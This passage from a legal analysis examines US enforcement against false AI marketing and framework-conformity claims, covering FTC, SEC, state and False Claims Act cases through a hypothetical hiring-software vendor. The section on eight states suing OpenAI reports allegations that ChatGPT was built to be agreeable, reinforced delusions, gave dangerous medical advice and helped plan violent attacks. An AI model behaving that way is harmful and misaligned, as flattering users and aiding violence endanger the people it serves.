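This is also the closest the FTC came in these cases to a dispute about NIST, but NIST was involved only as a testing laboratory. It tests face-recognition algorithms and publishes the results under each vendor's name, which gave the FTC ready-made evidence. NIST does nothing comparable for the AI RMF, so the FTC would need a company's own records to show that it does not follow the framework.

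Workado sold a tool that judges whether a person or an AI wrote a text, and advertised it as 98% accurate. Testing found it was about 53% accurate on non-academic text, the FTC explained in *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025). Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy. According to the complaint excerpt in Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends*, the model behind the tool was trained on abstracts of scholarly articles, and Workado had neither built the model nor tested it on the kind of writing its customers submitted.

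Companies could easily make the same mistake with frameworks. A firm that builds a hiring product on a large developer's model might repeat the developer's claim to follow the AI RMF. But much of the framework concerns a particular use of a system, such as who will rely on it and what happens to people when it errs. The developer of a general model cannot have assessed these things for the firm's product, so the firm needs its own basis for the claim.

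One term of the proposed order would suit conformity claims well. It required Workado to publish, within a day of making a claim about a detector, a statement on the same website describing its evidence. Under such an order, Tarnbrook could keep writing "We follow the NIST AI RMF" only if it also published an account of the assessment that found 32 subcategories unfinished. Customers could then do some of the checking that a ban on misleading claims leaves to the FTC.

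The other two cases concerned safety. Evolv sold AI-based scanners that schools place at their entrances. The FTC sued in November 2024, alleging that the company had overstated how well the scanners found weapons and how reliably they ignored harmless items. In 2022, a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used to stab another student. The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts. The same remedy would help an employer who had chosen a vendor because of a misleading certificate.

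Pieces Technologies sold hospitals software that summarises patients' records. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" (the frequency of serious invented statements) of less than 1 in 100,000. The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, concluded that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and settled with it in September 2024. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid nothing, but agreed to explain the meaning and calculation of any such measure it advertised. A similar rule would be sensible for companies that say they "follow" a voluntary framework, because having to define the word and say how they had checked would make it harder for them to mislead people.

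### Why there is no conformity row

No agency in the seven cases charged a company with falsely claiming to follow the AI RMF or to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Such a charge may exist elsewhere, since these cases are only part of the docket. Agencies also settle or drop some investigations without publicity.

Enforcers chose cases in which someone could measure the claim or customers had lost a definite sum. Tests could show that a knife got through a scanner, or that a detector was right about half the time. By contrast, an employer whose vendor skipped the bias evaluation will probably never find out, and one that does may be unable to prove a loss. False Privacy Shield claims also caused little obvious harm, but the FTC could check them against a list.

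For these reasons, an agency might not notice a false framework claim or might prefer another case, but they are not legal defences. The Privacy Shield orders show that the FTC will act on a false statement about a company's own practices. A company with a false framework claim on its website is breaking the law, though its risk of an FTC case in any given year is probably low.

A competitor may be a more likely source of trouble. The National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body that reviews national advertising, has already criticised AI claims that relied on users' impressions when the advertiser needed measurements. Its decisions have no legal force, but Fleischaker notes that regulators and plaintiffs' lawyers refer to them. A rival that had spent a year earning a full-scope ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would have good reason to complain to the Division about Tarnbrook's narrow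 one.

### The FTC after Rytr

Rytr sold an AI writing service that could produce customer reviews, among other things. In 2024 the FTC alleged that Rytr had given its users the means to deceive people, and that a service that generated reviews without regard to accuracy was unfair. Rytr settled and agreed not to offer a review-writing service.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 then told the FTC to review its existing orders and seek to change or set aside any that unduly burdened AI innovation. On 22 December 2025 the FTC reopened the Rytr case and set the order aside. According to DiResta, it concluded that the original complaint had not described a violation of Section 5. The FTC had not alleged that Rytr wrote deceptive marketing itself, that its product was inherently deceptive, or that it knew or had reason to know that its users would break the law.

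The cases since the reversal suggest that the FTC is still interested in AI. DiResta describes a "dual approach", in which the agency has backed away from treating an AI tool as unlawful because somebody might misuse it but still pursues companies that make false statements about their tools. The final Workado order, which the Commission approved 3–0 in August 2025, after the change of administration, fits this description. A conformity claim is a company's statement about itself, so it is the kind of claim the FTC still polices.

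The clearest example is the case the FTC announced on 21 May 2026 against CMG, a media company, and two small marketing firms, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works. They sold local businesses a service called Active Listening, claiming that AI would pick out relevant conversations from people's smart devices, with their consent, and use them to target advertisements. According to the FTC, the companies did not listen to any conversations. They bought email lists from data brokers and resold them at a large markup.

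The two small firms also faced a second count because they had written marketing material that CMG used to mislead its customers. This count relies on the "means and instrumentalities" theory that divided the commissioners over TRUSTe. DLA Piper believes this is the first such count since the Rytr reversal, and notes that the Rytr decision approved the theory's traditional use against a business that gives deceptive text to a seller.

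AI vendors often write such claims for their customers to publish. Suppose a vendor, Tarnbrook, gives employers a paragraph for their careers pages saying that they use "screening software that follows the NIST AI RMF", and the employers copy it in good faith. If the statement is deceptive, the FTC could pursue Tarnbrook for writing it, even though Tarnbrook never communicated with applicants. The employers could also be liable, since good faith is no defence to deception, but the FTC would be unlikely to pursue them.

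The Rytr decision also bears on certifiers that issue a badge with no room to state the certificate's scope. Such a badge isn't inherently deceptive, since a client can use it accurately, and a certifier that doesn't know about misuse is now fairly safe. But a certifier that has seen a client put the badge on products the certificate doesn't cover, and renews the client anyway, has reason to know about misuse. The FTC named reason to know as one of the facts missing from the Rytr case.

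CMG's customers were businesses, which is now normal in AI-washing cases. Seven of the last eight in DLA Piper's count concerned claims made to other businesses. This matters for conformity claims because corporate purchasing departments routinely ask whether a product's maker holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and private consumers hardly ever do. Tarnbrook could not object that the FTC protects only households. It could argue that a purchasing manager reads "certified" more carefully than a householder does, but it would need evidence that its own customers did.

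### Whether reducing bias could itself be deceptive

So far, companies have faced legal risk for claiming to manage bias when they do not. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy under which a company might get into trouble for managing bias without disclosing it.

In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models conflict with the FTC Act. The FTC responded by proposing its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) by a vote of 2–0. Comments closed on 31 July, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that the earlier cases mostly concerned what companies had said about their systems' abilities, whereas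 the proposal concerns objectives that companies build into their systems and do not mention.

In the FTC's view, AI companies have told customers, explicitly or by implication, that their systems aim at "output that faithfully and accurately achieves users' stated objectives". A company therefore deceives users if it deliberately steers the output towards some other objective without telling them. Ordinary errors, such as a chatbot's invented facts, do not count as deception because nobody designed them into the system. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) quotes the agency's example of a company that trains a model to correct "historical injustices" in its answers to factual questions. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026) gives the example of a system with hidden "equity" goals.

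The FTC adds that a company cannot defend itself by pointing to a state law that required the change, so a voluntary framework is certainly no defense either. The AI RMF would be a particularly weak defense because NIST leaves the company free to accept a bias it has found.

Whether bias mitigation falls under the proposal depends on how, if at all, the company changes the output. Evaluating bias and recording the result, which is all Measure 2.11 calls for, does not change the output and so does not steer it. Suppose Tarnbrook ran the evaluation and found that its software penalized applicants with employment gaps, many of them women who had taken maternity leave. If the gaps do not predict job performance, removing the penalty gives employers a ranking that better serves the objective they asked for, so the FTC's theory should not cover that change.

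Tarnbrook could instead move women up the list until men and women reached the interview stage at equal rates, whatever the software had predicted about their work, and tell no one. The proposal, on a natural reading, covers this, because the employer asked for the best candidates and received a list that Tarnbrook had arranged partly for another purpose. (Federal employment law separately forbids adjusting the scores of employment tests by race or sex.) Many cases would fall between these two examples. Developers often have several versions of a model with almost the same overall accuracy and choose the one with the smallest gap between groups. It is hard to say whether a developer that gives up half a percentage point of accuracy in this way has "steered" anything.

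Civil rights groups think the FTC's proposal is far too broad. In its *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law describes tenant-screening software that accepts white applicants and rejects Black applicants in the same circumstances. The committee argues that, under the FTC's theory, a company that tried to fix this could be deceiving its customers. It also cites NIST's 2022 guidance on identifying and managing bias as a federal finding that the proposal ignores. The example is powerful, but the FTC could reply that software that treats identical applicants differently is inaccurate, and that correcting it makes it more accurate. The committee has a stronger argument when it objects that the FTC gives no clear standard for an "unexpected objective".

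Other critics dispute the implied claim itself. Sayyed (2026) argues that it goes beyond the FTC's 1983 letter on deception, though he accepts the distinction between deliberate steering and technical error. The Lawyers' Committee similarly argues that deception depends on what a particular company said in context, not on a general belief about what consumers expect from AI.

That last argument helps a company that has made a conformity claim. An employer who has read "We follow the NIST AI RMF" has some reason to expect the company to work on bias, since NIST lists fairness among the seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. But the claim would be a weak disclosure. The FTC wants disclosures prominent and persistent enough to change what people expect, and does not think a line in the terms of service would do. Arnold & Porter is unsure whether a company's statement that its outputs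 comply with anti-discrimination law would be enough, and naming a framework tells a reader less than that.

Under the two theories, statement B may be deceptive if Tarnbrook claims to follow the framework but ignores bias, and the FTC may object if Tarnbrook corrects for bias in secret. Tarnbrook can avoid both problems by describing the adjustment where employers will see it, for example in a line above each ranking explaining that the software disregards employment gaps and why. The records that the AI RMF calls for would also help. In *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), Arnold & Porter advises developers to be able to show that they changed a model's outputs for disclosed, legitimate reasons. However, the same records would prove that an undisclosed change was deliberate.

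All this rests on a proposed policy statement. Such a statement describes how an agency intends to use its powers but does not bind courts. The FTC would still have to prove in each case that customers were likely to be misled about something that mattered to them.

### Eight states against OpenAI

State attorneys general can sue without the FTC's agreement. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in their own state's courts. All but Arizona's Kris Mayes are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), which first appeared in the newsletter Platformer. Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, in June, and the Canadian province of British Columbia sued in September.

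Much of the states' case is about how ChatGPT behaves. They allege that OpenAI designed it to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that it reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violent attacks. They also allege that OpenAI deceived the public by saying the product was safe. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused the company of "lying to Iowans", and Mayes's office announced that it was suing over *Deceiving Arizonans about the Safety of ChatGPT*. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that each state is suing under its general consumer-protection law. The attorneys general also want stronger safeguards, particularly for young users.

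OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it would keep adding safeguards. It pointed to ChatGPT for Teens, which it had introduced in August with tighter limits and parental controls. It also said it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry, not just one company. These points don't fully answer the deception claim. It is fair to say that no system is perfect when accused of running a chatbot that sometimes does harm, but the states will reply that a company that knows its product is imperfect should not tell parents it is safe.

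The suits are less than two months old, and the courts have probably not yet ruled on whether an assurance of safety is specific enough to be false. OpenAI has every reason to argue that it is not. If the courts disagree, companies will find it difficult to argue that "We follow the NIST AI RMF" is too vague, because it refers to a published document with numbered outcomes. Eight courts will apply eight statutes, so one favourable ruling will not settle the matter for OpenAI.

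More money is at stake than in a first case under Section 5, which carries no penalty. The same consumer-protection strategy had already won $942 million from Meta, according to Platformer. State statutes can also penalize a first violation. In Colorado, which is not among the eight, the maximum is $20,000 per violation. A company that repeats a false sentence to hundreds of customers in such a state could owe far more than the cost of removing it.

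## Vague claims, specific claims and securities fraud

OpenAI may tell the eight state courts that its assurances of safety were too general to be false. Companies have made that argument in securities cases for decades. When a share price drops, shareholders review the company's past statements, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, may do the same. Judges then decide which statements were specific enough to sue over. Tarnbrook's shares trade on a US exchange, so a judge could assess its three statements this way even though it wrote them for employers.

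### Puffery

Puffery is praise or aspiration too vague for a court to call true or false. Nobody can check whether a service is "world-class" or a board is "committed to the highest standards", and courts assume that investors know this and don't rely on such phrases. Without this rule, every corporate scandal would also be a securities case, because almost every company says it values integrity and a manager's misconduct would turn that statement into fraud.

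A statement of present fact is either true or false when the company makes it. "We test every release for bias" is false if the last release went out untested, whereas "We aim to test our software for bias" is true as long as the company sincerely has that aim, however little testing it has done. Many statements about responsible AI fall somewhere in between, and judges classify them by their level of detail and their context. Even a vague reassurance can mislead if the company gave it to calm a specific fear.

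The federal appeals court in New York considered something close to a conformity claim in *Singh v. Cigna* (2019). Cigna, a health insurer, had told investors that it had policies and procedures for complying with the law and put significant resources into compliance. Medicare officials then found serious failings and barred it from enrolling new customers in some of its plans, and its share price fell. The court held that the statements were too generic for investors to rely on. But Cigna had not named a standard, and a company that names the AI RMF will find it a little harder to argue that its claim was too vague.

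Companies can also hedge by presenting a claim as a belief. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not false just because it turns out to be wrong, but it can still mislead if the speaker leaves out facts about how it reached the opinion. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. "We believe our practices align with the NIST AI RMF" has the same defect if nobody compared the practices with the framework.

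### What turns a false statement into securities fraud

The main anti-fraud provision is the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which both the agency and private investors can enforce. To violate it, a company must have said something false, or something that misleads because of what it leaves out. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that silence alone is not enough. A company that never mentions the AI RMF therefore cannot violate the rule by failing to follow the framework.

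The statement must also be material. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think that it significantly changed the "total mix" of available information. That mix includes far more than a company's formal filings.

Finally, the speaker must have known that the statement was misleading or been reckless, meaning that they ignored a danger so obvious that they must have been aware of it. This is the largest difference from Section 5 of the FTC Act, under which an honest mistake can be a deceptive practice. The SEC can avoid this requirement when a company is offering or selling securities, because parts of Section 17(a) of the Securities Act require only negligence.

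Unlike the SEC, private investors must show that they relied on the statement and lost money when the truth came out. They must also plead facts that strongly suggest knowledge or recklessness before they can demand any of the company's documents, whereas the SEC can subpoena internal assessments before it sues. A damaging internal scorecard is therefore much more likely to appear in an SEC complaint than in the shareholders' initial complaint.

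### SolarWinds' website and its scorecards

The SEC's case against SolarWinds, which sells network-monitoring software, centred on such scorecards. In 2020 Russian intelligence operatives hid malicious code in updates to the company's Orion product. About 18,000 customers could have received the code, though SolarWinds' *Setting the Record Straight on the SEC and SUNBURST* (2023) puts the number affected at roughly 100.

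SolarWinds had kept a "Security Statement" on its website since before its shares began trading in 2018. The page described the company's password rules, limits on employees' access to systems and methods for writing secure software. It also said that the company "follows the NIST Cybersecurity Framework", which predates NIST's AI RMF. In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, for fraud. *SolarWinds Dismissed* (Tannenbaum, Rudawski et al., 2025) calls the case the agency's first cybersecurity enforcement action against an individual security officer.

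The SEC had two kinds of evidence against the NIST sentence. SolarWinds had scored itself against the framework on a scale from 0 to 5 and had given itself many 0s and 1s. In 2019 it had also reviewed some products against Special Publication 800-53, a stricter NIST catalogue of security controls for federal systems, and found 21 of 325 controls in place (about 6%).

SolarWinds replied that the review was preliminary, covered only a few products that the attack had not affected, and measured them against a different set of standards. It said that its overall score on the Cybersecurity Framework in 2019 was a 3, which it called strong, and that the framework sets no minimum. Its main argument was that using the framework to assess its security and plan improvements, as it had done, is "precisely what following the NIST CSF means."

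SolarWinds's argument is partly persuasive, because a company can follow the Cybersecurity Framework and still fail an 800-53 review. But SolarWinds went too far in claiming that the review had "nothing to do" with the framework, because NIST lists 800-53 controls as ways to achieve the framework's outcomes. The overall score is also weaker evidence than the company suggested, since a 3 can include several 0s and 1s if other areas score well.

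### The July 2024 ruling

SolarWinds asked the court to dismiss the case, so Judge Paul Engelmayer of the federal court in Manhattan had to assume that the SEC's allegations were true and decide whether they would amount to a violation. In a 107-page opinion on 18 July 2024, he dismissed most of the claims.

Engelmayer let the claims about access and passwords proceed. The website said that SolarWinds gave employees only the access their jobs required and enforced complex passwords. The SEC alleged that the company had handed out administrator rights widely for years and that the password "solarwinds123" had protected a public server for distributing software updates. An outside researcher discovered the password lapse in November 2019, according to American Banker's *SEC settles with SolarWinds and its CISO over 2020 breach*. A reader could compare these allegations with the website's statements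 and see the contradiction. Engelmayer also found enough to suggest that Brown had known of the problems, and he attributed that knowledge to the company, as Perkins Coie's *SEC Dismisses Cyber Disclosure Case Against SolarWinds and CISO* explains.

Judge Engelmayer rejected SolarWinds' argument that a technical page for customers could not mislead investors. Anyone could read the page, so it was part of the total mix of information available to investors. Investors in a business-software company have reason to read what it tells customers, because its revenue depends on whether customers believe it. This part of the ruling matters for conformity claims because most of them appear on pages written for buyers.

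In press releases, blog posts and podcasts, SolarWinds and Brown had spoken in general terms about how seriously they took security, and Engelmayer called this puffery. He also accepted the warnings in the company's filings that its systems were vulnerable to attack. But those warnings did not excuse the false statement about passwords on its website, because a general admission that things may go wrong doesn't correct a specific falsehood.

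In footnote 31, the judge declined to rule on the NIST sentence because the access and password claims were enough to keep the case over the Security Statement alive. Cooley's *Federal Court Dismisses Bulk of SEC's Complaint Against SolarWinds in Cyberattack Case* overstates the ruling when it lists, among the dismissed claims, an attempt to base liability on a company's scores against a nonbinding framework. American Banker is closer when it reports that the judge was sceptical of the NIST claim. The two sides evidently thought the sentence still mattered, because they went on to negotiate agreed facts about it.

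### How the case ended

In April 2025 SolarWinds moved for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial when the undisputed facts leave a jury nothing to decide. By then the SEC had signed a joint statement of facts in which, Tannenbaum and colleagues report, it accepted that SolarWinds had used the NIST framework in the relevant years, assigned access by role, enforced password complexity and tested its software for weaknesses. MLex's *SolarWinds moves for judgment against US SEC claims over cyberattack* (2025) quotes the company's statement to the court that the agency now "admits that SolarWinds routinely implemented each of the challenged policies."

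In June the SEC asked for a trial, still accusing SolarWinds of hiding "pervasively poor cybersecurity practices", according to *SEC Calls For Trial In SolarWinds Data Breach Suit* (Corso, 2025). That accusation is compatible with its earlier concessions, because a company can routinely enforce its password rules and still fail often enough to make "all systems" untrue. But the SEC had little left to argue about the framework once it accepted that SolarWinds used it.

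The parties announced a settlement in principle on 2 July 2025 but never completed it. On 20 November the SEC dropped the remaining claims with prejudice, so it cannot bring them again. The SEC's notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), attributes the decision to the agency's "discretion" and says it does not necessarily reflect the agency's position on any other case. The lawyer Caleb Skeath notes that the stipulation of dismissal also cites the 2024 ruling.

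So no court has decided whether SolarWinds' NIST sentence was false. One trial judge's opinion remains, which other judges may find persuasive but need not follow. Tannenbaum and colleagues think that a slightly different view of the facts could have reversed the result. They also see the SEC narrowing its focus to egregious misstatements that harm investors. As recently as October 2024, the agency charged four other companies over how they had described cyber risks and intrusions connected with the same attack. Morrison Foerster's *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds* suggests that the agency may now hesitate to bring such cases. Shareholders can still bring their own lawsuits.

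### Whether honest self-assessment becomes dangerous

SolarWinds' reading of "follows" makes the claim almost impossible to disprove. If following a framework means assessing yourself against it and working on the gaps, then even a scorecard full of 0s is evidence that the company follows it. The claim would be false only if the company never made an assessment, or made one and ignored it. FTC staff raised a related difficulty when they wrote that nobody can "comply" with the Cybersecurity Framework, and the AI RMF has the same design.

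The assessment itself, however, records what the company knew about particular practices. A low score for access control is considerable evidence that SolarWinds did not limit employees' access as its website promised, though it is little evidence that the company failed to follow the framework.

Thirty security professionals and organisations filed a brief supporting SolarWinds (Chief Information Security Officers and Cybersecurity Organizations, 2024). They pointed out that self-assessment is one of the framework's purposes. A competent assessment finds faults, and an organisation may be working through hundreds or thousands of them at any moment. They argued that security officers will become less candid with their superiors if the SEC can present those findings as proof of fraud. The SEC answered in its *Amended Complaint* (2024) that the case was not about good but imperfect attempts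 at compliance.

The security officers have a point about fraud in particular. Under Section 5 an assessment changes little, since a company without one lacks substantiation anyway. Under Rule 10b-5 an assessment can supply proof of knowledge that the SEC would otherwise lack, so a company that never assessed its systems has a better defence than one that did and found problems. Publishing a detailed claim about every system without checking any of them may still be reckless, and the SEC can sometimes rely on negligence. But recklessness is harder to prove than knowledge recorded in an email.

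The scorecards hurt SolarWinds only because the claims on its website went further than the scorecards supported. A company can correct a web page in an afternoon, but coordination is harder because the people who write assessments often have no say over the marketing copy. Requiring someone to check the public claims after each assessment would remove most of the danger.

Securities enforcement will probably affect the wording of assessments more than their number. Large customers will keep asking for them, and ISO/IEC 42001 requires internal audits, but staff who have seen the SEC quote an officer's messages may write blander assessments. In its June 2025 brief, quoted in MLex's *US SEC opposes SolarWinds' motion for summary judgment* (2025), the agency attacked a defendant for "disclaiming his own incriminating words as 'hyperbole'". It is hard to know how much the wording has changed,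 since companies don't publish their internal reports.

Companies can more easily reduce the legal risk of public statements by making them vaguer. Since December 2023, SEC rules have required listed companies to describe how they manage cyber risk, and many now name the NIST Cybersecurity Framework in their annual reports. Many of them add that they use it as a guide and do not claim to meet any particular technical standard or requirement. This wording is accurate and protects the company well, but investors learn from it only that someone has consulted the framework, which is about as much as they would learn from "informed by".

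### Cases over AI claims

In March 2024 the SEC settled its first cases over exaggerated AI claims, against two investment advisers. Delphia had said that it used its clients' data in AI models that chose investments, but it had no such capability. Global Predictions had called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser but could not substantiate the claim. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, and neither admitted wrongdoing.

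The SEC relied on the law governing investment advisers, rather than Rule 10b-5, against both firms. Under that law, carelessness can be enough for liability, and a marketing rule forbids advisers to state a material fact unless they reasonably expect that they can prove it on demand. The marketing rule is similar to the FTC's substantiation policy. An investment adviser that advertised "our models follow the NIST AI RMF" would therefore need evidence ready for the SEC, while an ordinary listed company like Tarnbrook has no such duty under securities law.

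In January 2025 the SEC settled, without a fine, with Presto Automation, a listed company that sold restaurants a voice system for taking drive-through orders. Presto had claimed that the system eliminated the need for human order-takers, but people were helping with the great majority of orders. That month a federal judge in New York let shareholders of GigaCloud, an online marketplace for bulky goods such as furniture, pursue a claim that its offering documents had described AI that the company did not use.

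All of these disputes were about whether the AI existed or worked. Statements about responsible AI or named standards are less likely to get that far, even when they are false. Shareholders need a fall in the share price that they can trace to the truth coming out, and a report that a company has not implemented Measure 2.11 of the AI RMF would not cause one. The fall would come later, after a discrimination suit or the loss of a large customer. Shareholders' lawyers would then search the company's website for statements that the bad news contradicted, and a conformity claim might be the most specific one they found.

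### What Tarnbrook's investors could say

An investor's securities fraud claim based on statement A, "Our governance is informed by the NIST AI RMF," would fail. The statement is true, and a reasonable investor would be very unlikely to value the shares differently because of it.

Statement B, "We follow the NIST AI RMF", is safer under securities fraud law than under Section 5. Tarnbrook did what SolarWinds said "following" a framework means: it assessed itself against the framework and assigned staff to the gaps. An investor would have to persuade the judge to adopt a stricter meaning and then show that Tarnbrook knew investors would understand the statement that way, which looks difficult on the SolarWinds record. Tarnbrook's position would be much worse if it stopped work on the gaps and left the statement up.

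The internal assessment poses a greater legal risk for other claims Tarnbrook might make. If a page for employers promised that "every model is tested for bias before release", the unfinished bias subcategory in the assessment would be strong evidence that the promise was false. If the head of compliance had approved the page, the assessment would also be strong evidence that Tarnbrook knew this. Tarnbrook could not defend itself by arguing that the page was meant only for employers. Whether the promise was material would depend on the business. If large employers insist on bias testing before they sign, investors have reason to care about it too.

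Statement C, "We are certified to ISO/IEC 42001", is too specific for Tarnbrook to dismiss as puffery. Its literal truth is not a complete defence, because the statement omits that the certificate covers only the hosting unit. Tarnbrook could hardly deny knowing about this limit, but its best argument might be that nobody there realised how investors would read "we".

Materiality would probably decide the case, and it would depend on the sales records. If a few customers had asked about the certificate in passing, the suit would fail. If instead a bank that provided a tenth of Tarnbrook's revenue had required certification of the ranking software, accepted the certificate without reading it, and cancelled when it learned the scope, the share price would fall and shareholders could identify the cause. Their lawyers would look first for any annual report or investor presentation in which Tarnbrook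 had repeated the sentence beside a description of its ranking product.

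## Claims of conformity in sales to government

If a federal agency, rather than a bank, had relied on Tarnbrook's certificate, the share price would not matter, because the government could sue for its own loss under the False Claims Act. Congress passed the Act during the Civil War to deal with dishonest suppliers. The government can recover three times its loss, and an employee who knows about the falsehood can start the case and keep part of the money.

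### What the government has to prove

Under this Act, a claim is a request for federal money, usually a supplier's invoice. A bill to a university that pays with a federal grant can also count. A statement on a website is not a claim, so Tarnbrook could say publicly that it follows the NIST AI RMF without coming under the Act until it asked for federal money.

The claim must be false. When the dispute is about a standard, the invoice is usually accurate and the falsehood is elsewhere in the sale. The supplier may have certified that it met the standard, or won the contract by saying so, in which case courts can treat every later invoice as false. It may also have told a half-truth. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), a Massachusetts clinic had billed Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, for therapy by staff who lacked the required licences and training. The bills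 did not mention this, so a reader would have assumed the staff were qualified. The Supreme Court compared the clinic to a land seller who mentions two roads planned nearby but not a third that might cut the property in half.

The supplier must also have known the claim was false. Under the Act, knowing includes deliberately avoiding the truth and recklessly disregarding it, and the government need not prove an intent to defraud. In *SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court held unanimously that knowledge depends on what the company believed when it submitted the claim. Pharmacies had reported their "usual and customary" prices to government health programmes without counting the discounts that many customers received. A lower court had ruled for them because a reasonable person could have read the phrase their way, whatever they believed at the time. Under the Supreme Court's ruling, a company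 accused of lying about following the AI RMF can't rely on a loose reading of "follows" that its lawyers thought of afterwards.

Finally, the falsehood must be material, meaning that it could naturally influence the decision to pay. The Court in *Escobar* called this standard demanding. A contract that labels a requirement a condition of payment helps the government prove materiality but doesn't settle the question, and minor breaches are not material. If the agency knew about the problem and still paid in full, that is strong evidence that the problem was not material.

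A supplier that loses owes triple damages plus a penalty of at least $14,308, on the 2025 scale, for each false claim. A whistleblower who brought the case receives 15% to 25% of the money recovered if the Justice Department takes over the suit, and 25% to 30% if it does not.

### Illumina's statements about ISO and NIST

Between February 2016 and September 2023, Illumina sold ten models of DNA sequencing machine to federal agencies, including NASA, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Smithsonian Institution. The machines ran two Illumina programs, Local Run Manager and Universal Copy Service. Erica Lenore, a former Illumina director, sued the company on the government's behalf in September 2023. Sidley Austin's *DOJ Reaches $9.8 Million Settlement with Genetic Testing Company Illumina Inc* summarises the allegation as a failure to address known vulnerabilities that may have put patients'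 data at risk.

In its *Settlement Agreement* with Illumina, the Justice Department gives several reasons for alleging that the bills were false. Most concern the company's conduct: it allegedly left security out of the design and monitoring of its software knowingly, gave its product-security staff too few resources, and did not adequately correct features that made the machines vulnerable. The remaining allegation is that Illumina falsely claimed that the software conformed to cybersecurity standards, including those of ISO and NIST.

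The government contended that the bills were false whether or not anyone had broken into a machine. An agency that pays for a secure machine and receives an insecure one loses money as soon as it pays. By the same reasoning, an agency that bought hiring software because of a false claim about bias testing would not have to find an applicant the software had treated unfairly to show that the bills were false.

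Illumina agreed in July 2025 to pay $9.8 million plus interest, of which $1.9 million went to Lenore. The $9.8 million was about 2.3 times the $4.3 million designated as restitution in the agreement. Illumina denied the allegations, and the Justice Department's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* notes that there was no determination of liability. According to White & Case's *DOJ Secures First of Its Kind Cybersecurity False Claims Act Settlement*, Illumina said it settled to avoid the expense and distraction of litigation, and that it had fixed the software between 2022 and 2024.

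Of these settlements, this one comes closest to a case about a voluntary framework, but it is a weak precedent. No court tested the theory, and the agreement does not name the ISO and NIST standards or quote what Illumina had told its customers about them. It also does not divide the money among the allegations, so Illumina might have paid about as much to settle the allegations about vulnerabilities alone.

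Commentators also disagree about where Illumina's obligation came from. White & Case say the case concerned federal requirements for medical devices, and report an allegation that Illumina had certified its compliance to the Food and Drug Administration. In an opinion piece for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Liyue Sigle and Monia Reding argue that Illumina misrepresented the machines by selling them as though they met required standards, and think that enforcers now treat cybersecurity as an express condition of payment. The agreement identifies no contract term or regulation that made the standards compulsory. If the theory is sound, a supplier can owe money for a false statement about a standard it did not have to follow.

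### When the contract names the standard

In most of the government's cybersecurity cases, the contract already required the company to follow a security standard. NIST's Special Publication 800-171 lists 110 security requirements for companies that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. The Defense Department includes a clause in its contracts that requires suppliers to implement the publication, and it also has suppliers score themselves against it.

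| Settlement | Amount | What the supplier allegedly failed to meet | What made it binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn State, October 2024 | $1.25 million | NIST SP 800-171 | Defense Department and NASA contracts |
| Health Net and Centene, February 2025 | $11.25 million | Security requirements, including scans for vulnerabilities | Contracts to run military health insurance |
| MORSECORP, March 2025 | $4.6 million | NIST SP 800-171 | Defense Department contracts |
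| Illumina, July 2025 | $9.8 million | Unnamed ISO and NIST standards, among other things | No contract term cited |
| Honeywell Aerospace, September 2026 | $2.04 million | NIST SP 800-171, on one network | Defense Department contract and regulation |
| ILC, November 2026 | $13 million | Security plans and safeguards for data stored in the cloud | Army, Missile Defense Agency and NASA contracts |

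Penn State allegedly failed to put the required safeguards in place and misreported its scores, according to White & Case. Health Net and its parent company, Centene, allegedly certified compliance while ignoring warnings from their staff and auditors.

MORSECORP's case is the closest to Tarnbrook's. The company had reported a score of 104 out of 110. In July 2022 an outside consultant told it that its real score was minus 142, but it did not correct the figure until June 2023, after the government had subpoenaed it. The consultant's report gave the government proof of knowledge, much as SolarWinds' scorecards did for the SEC.

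A contract clause makes the government's case much easier. The government does not have to argue about what a buyer would understand by "follows", because the contract names a document with 110 requirements and it can check whether the supplier met each one. Materiality is also easier to show, since the agency thought the standard important enough to write into the contract. But a clause that only told the supplier to "follow the NIST AI RMF" would help the agency little, because the AI RMF has no fixed requirements. An agency that wants an enforceable clause should list the subcategories it cares about or attach a profile.

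A voluntary framework can also become binding through the supplier's own bid. Agencies often make the winning proposal part of the contract, so a statement of conformity copied from the supplier's website becomes a contractual promise. Failing to keep that promise is ordinarily a breach of contract, with ordinary damages. It becomes a false claim if the supplier knew the statement was untrue when it bid, or sent invoices while hiding a failure that mattered to the agency.

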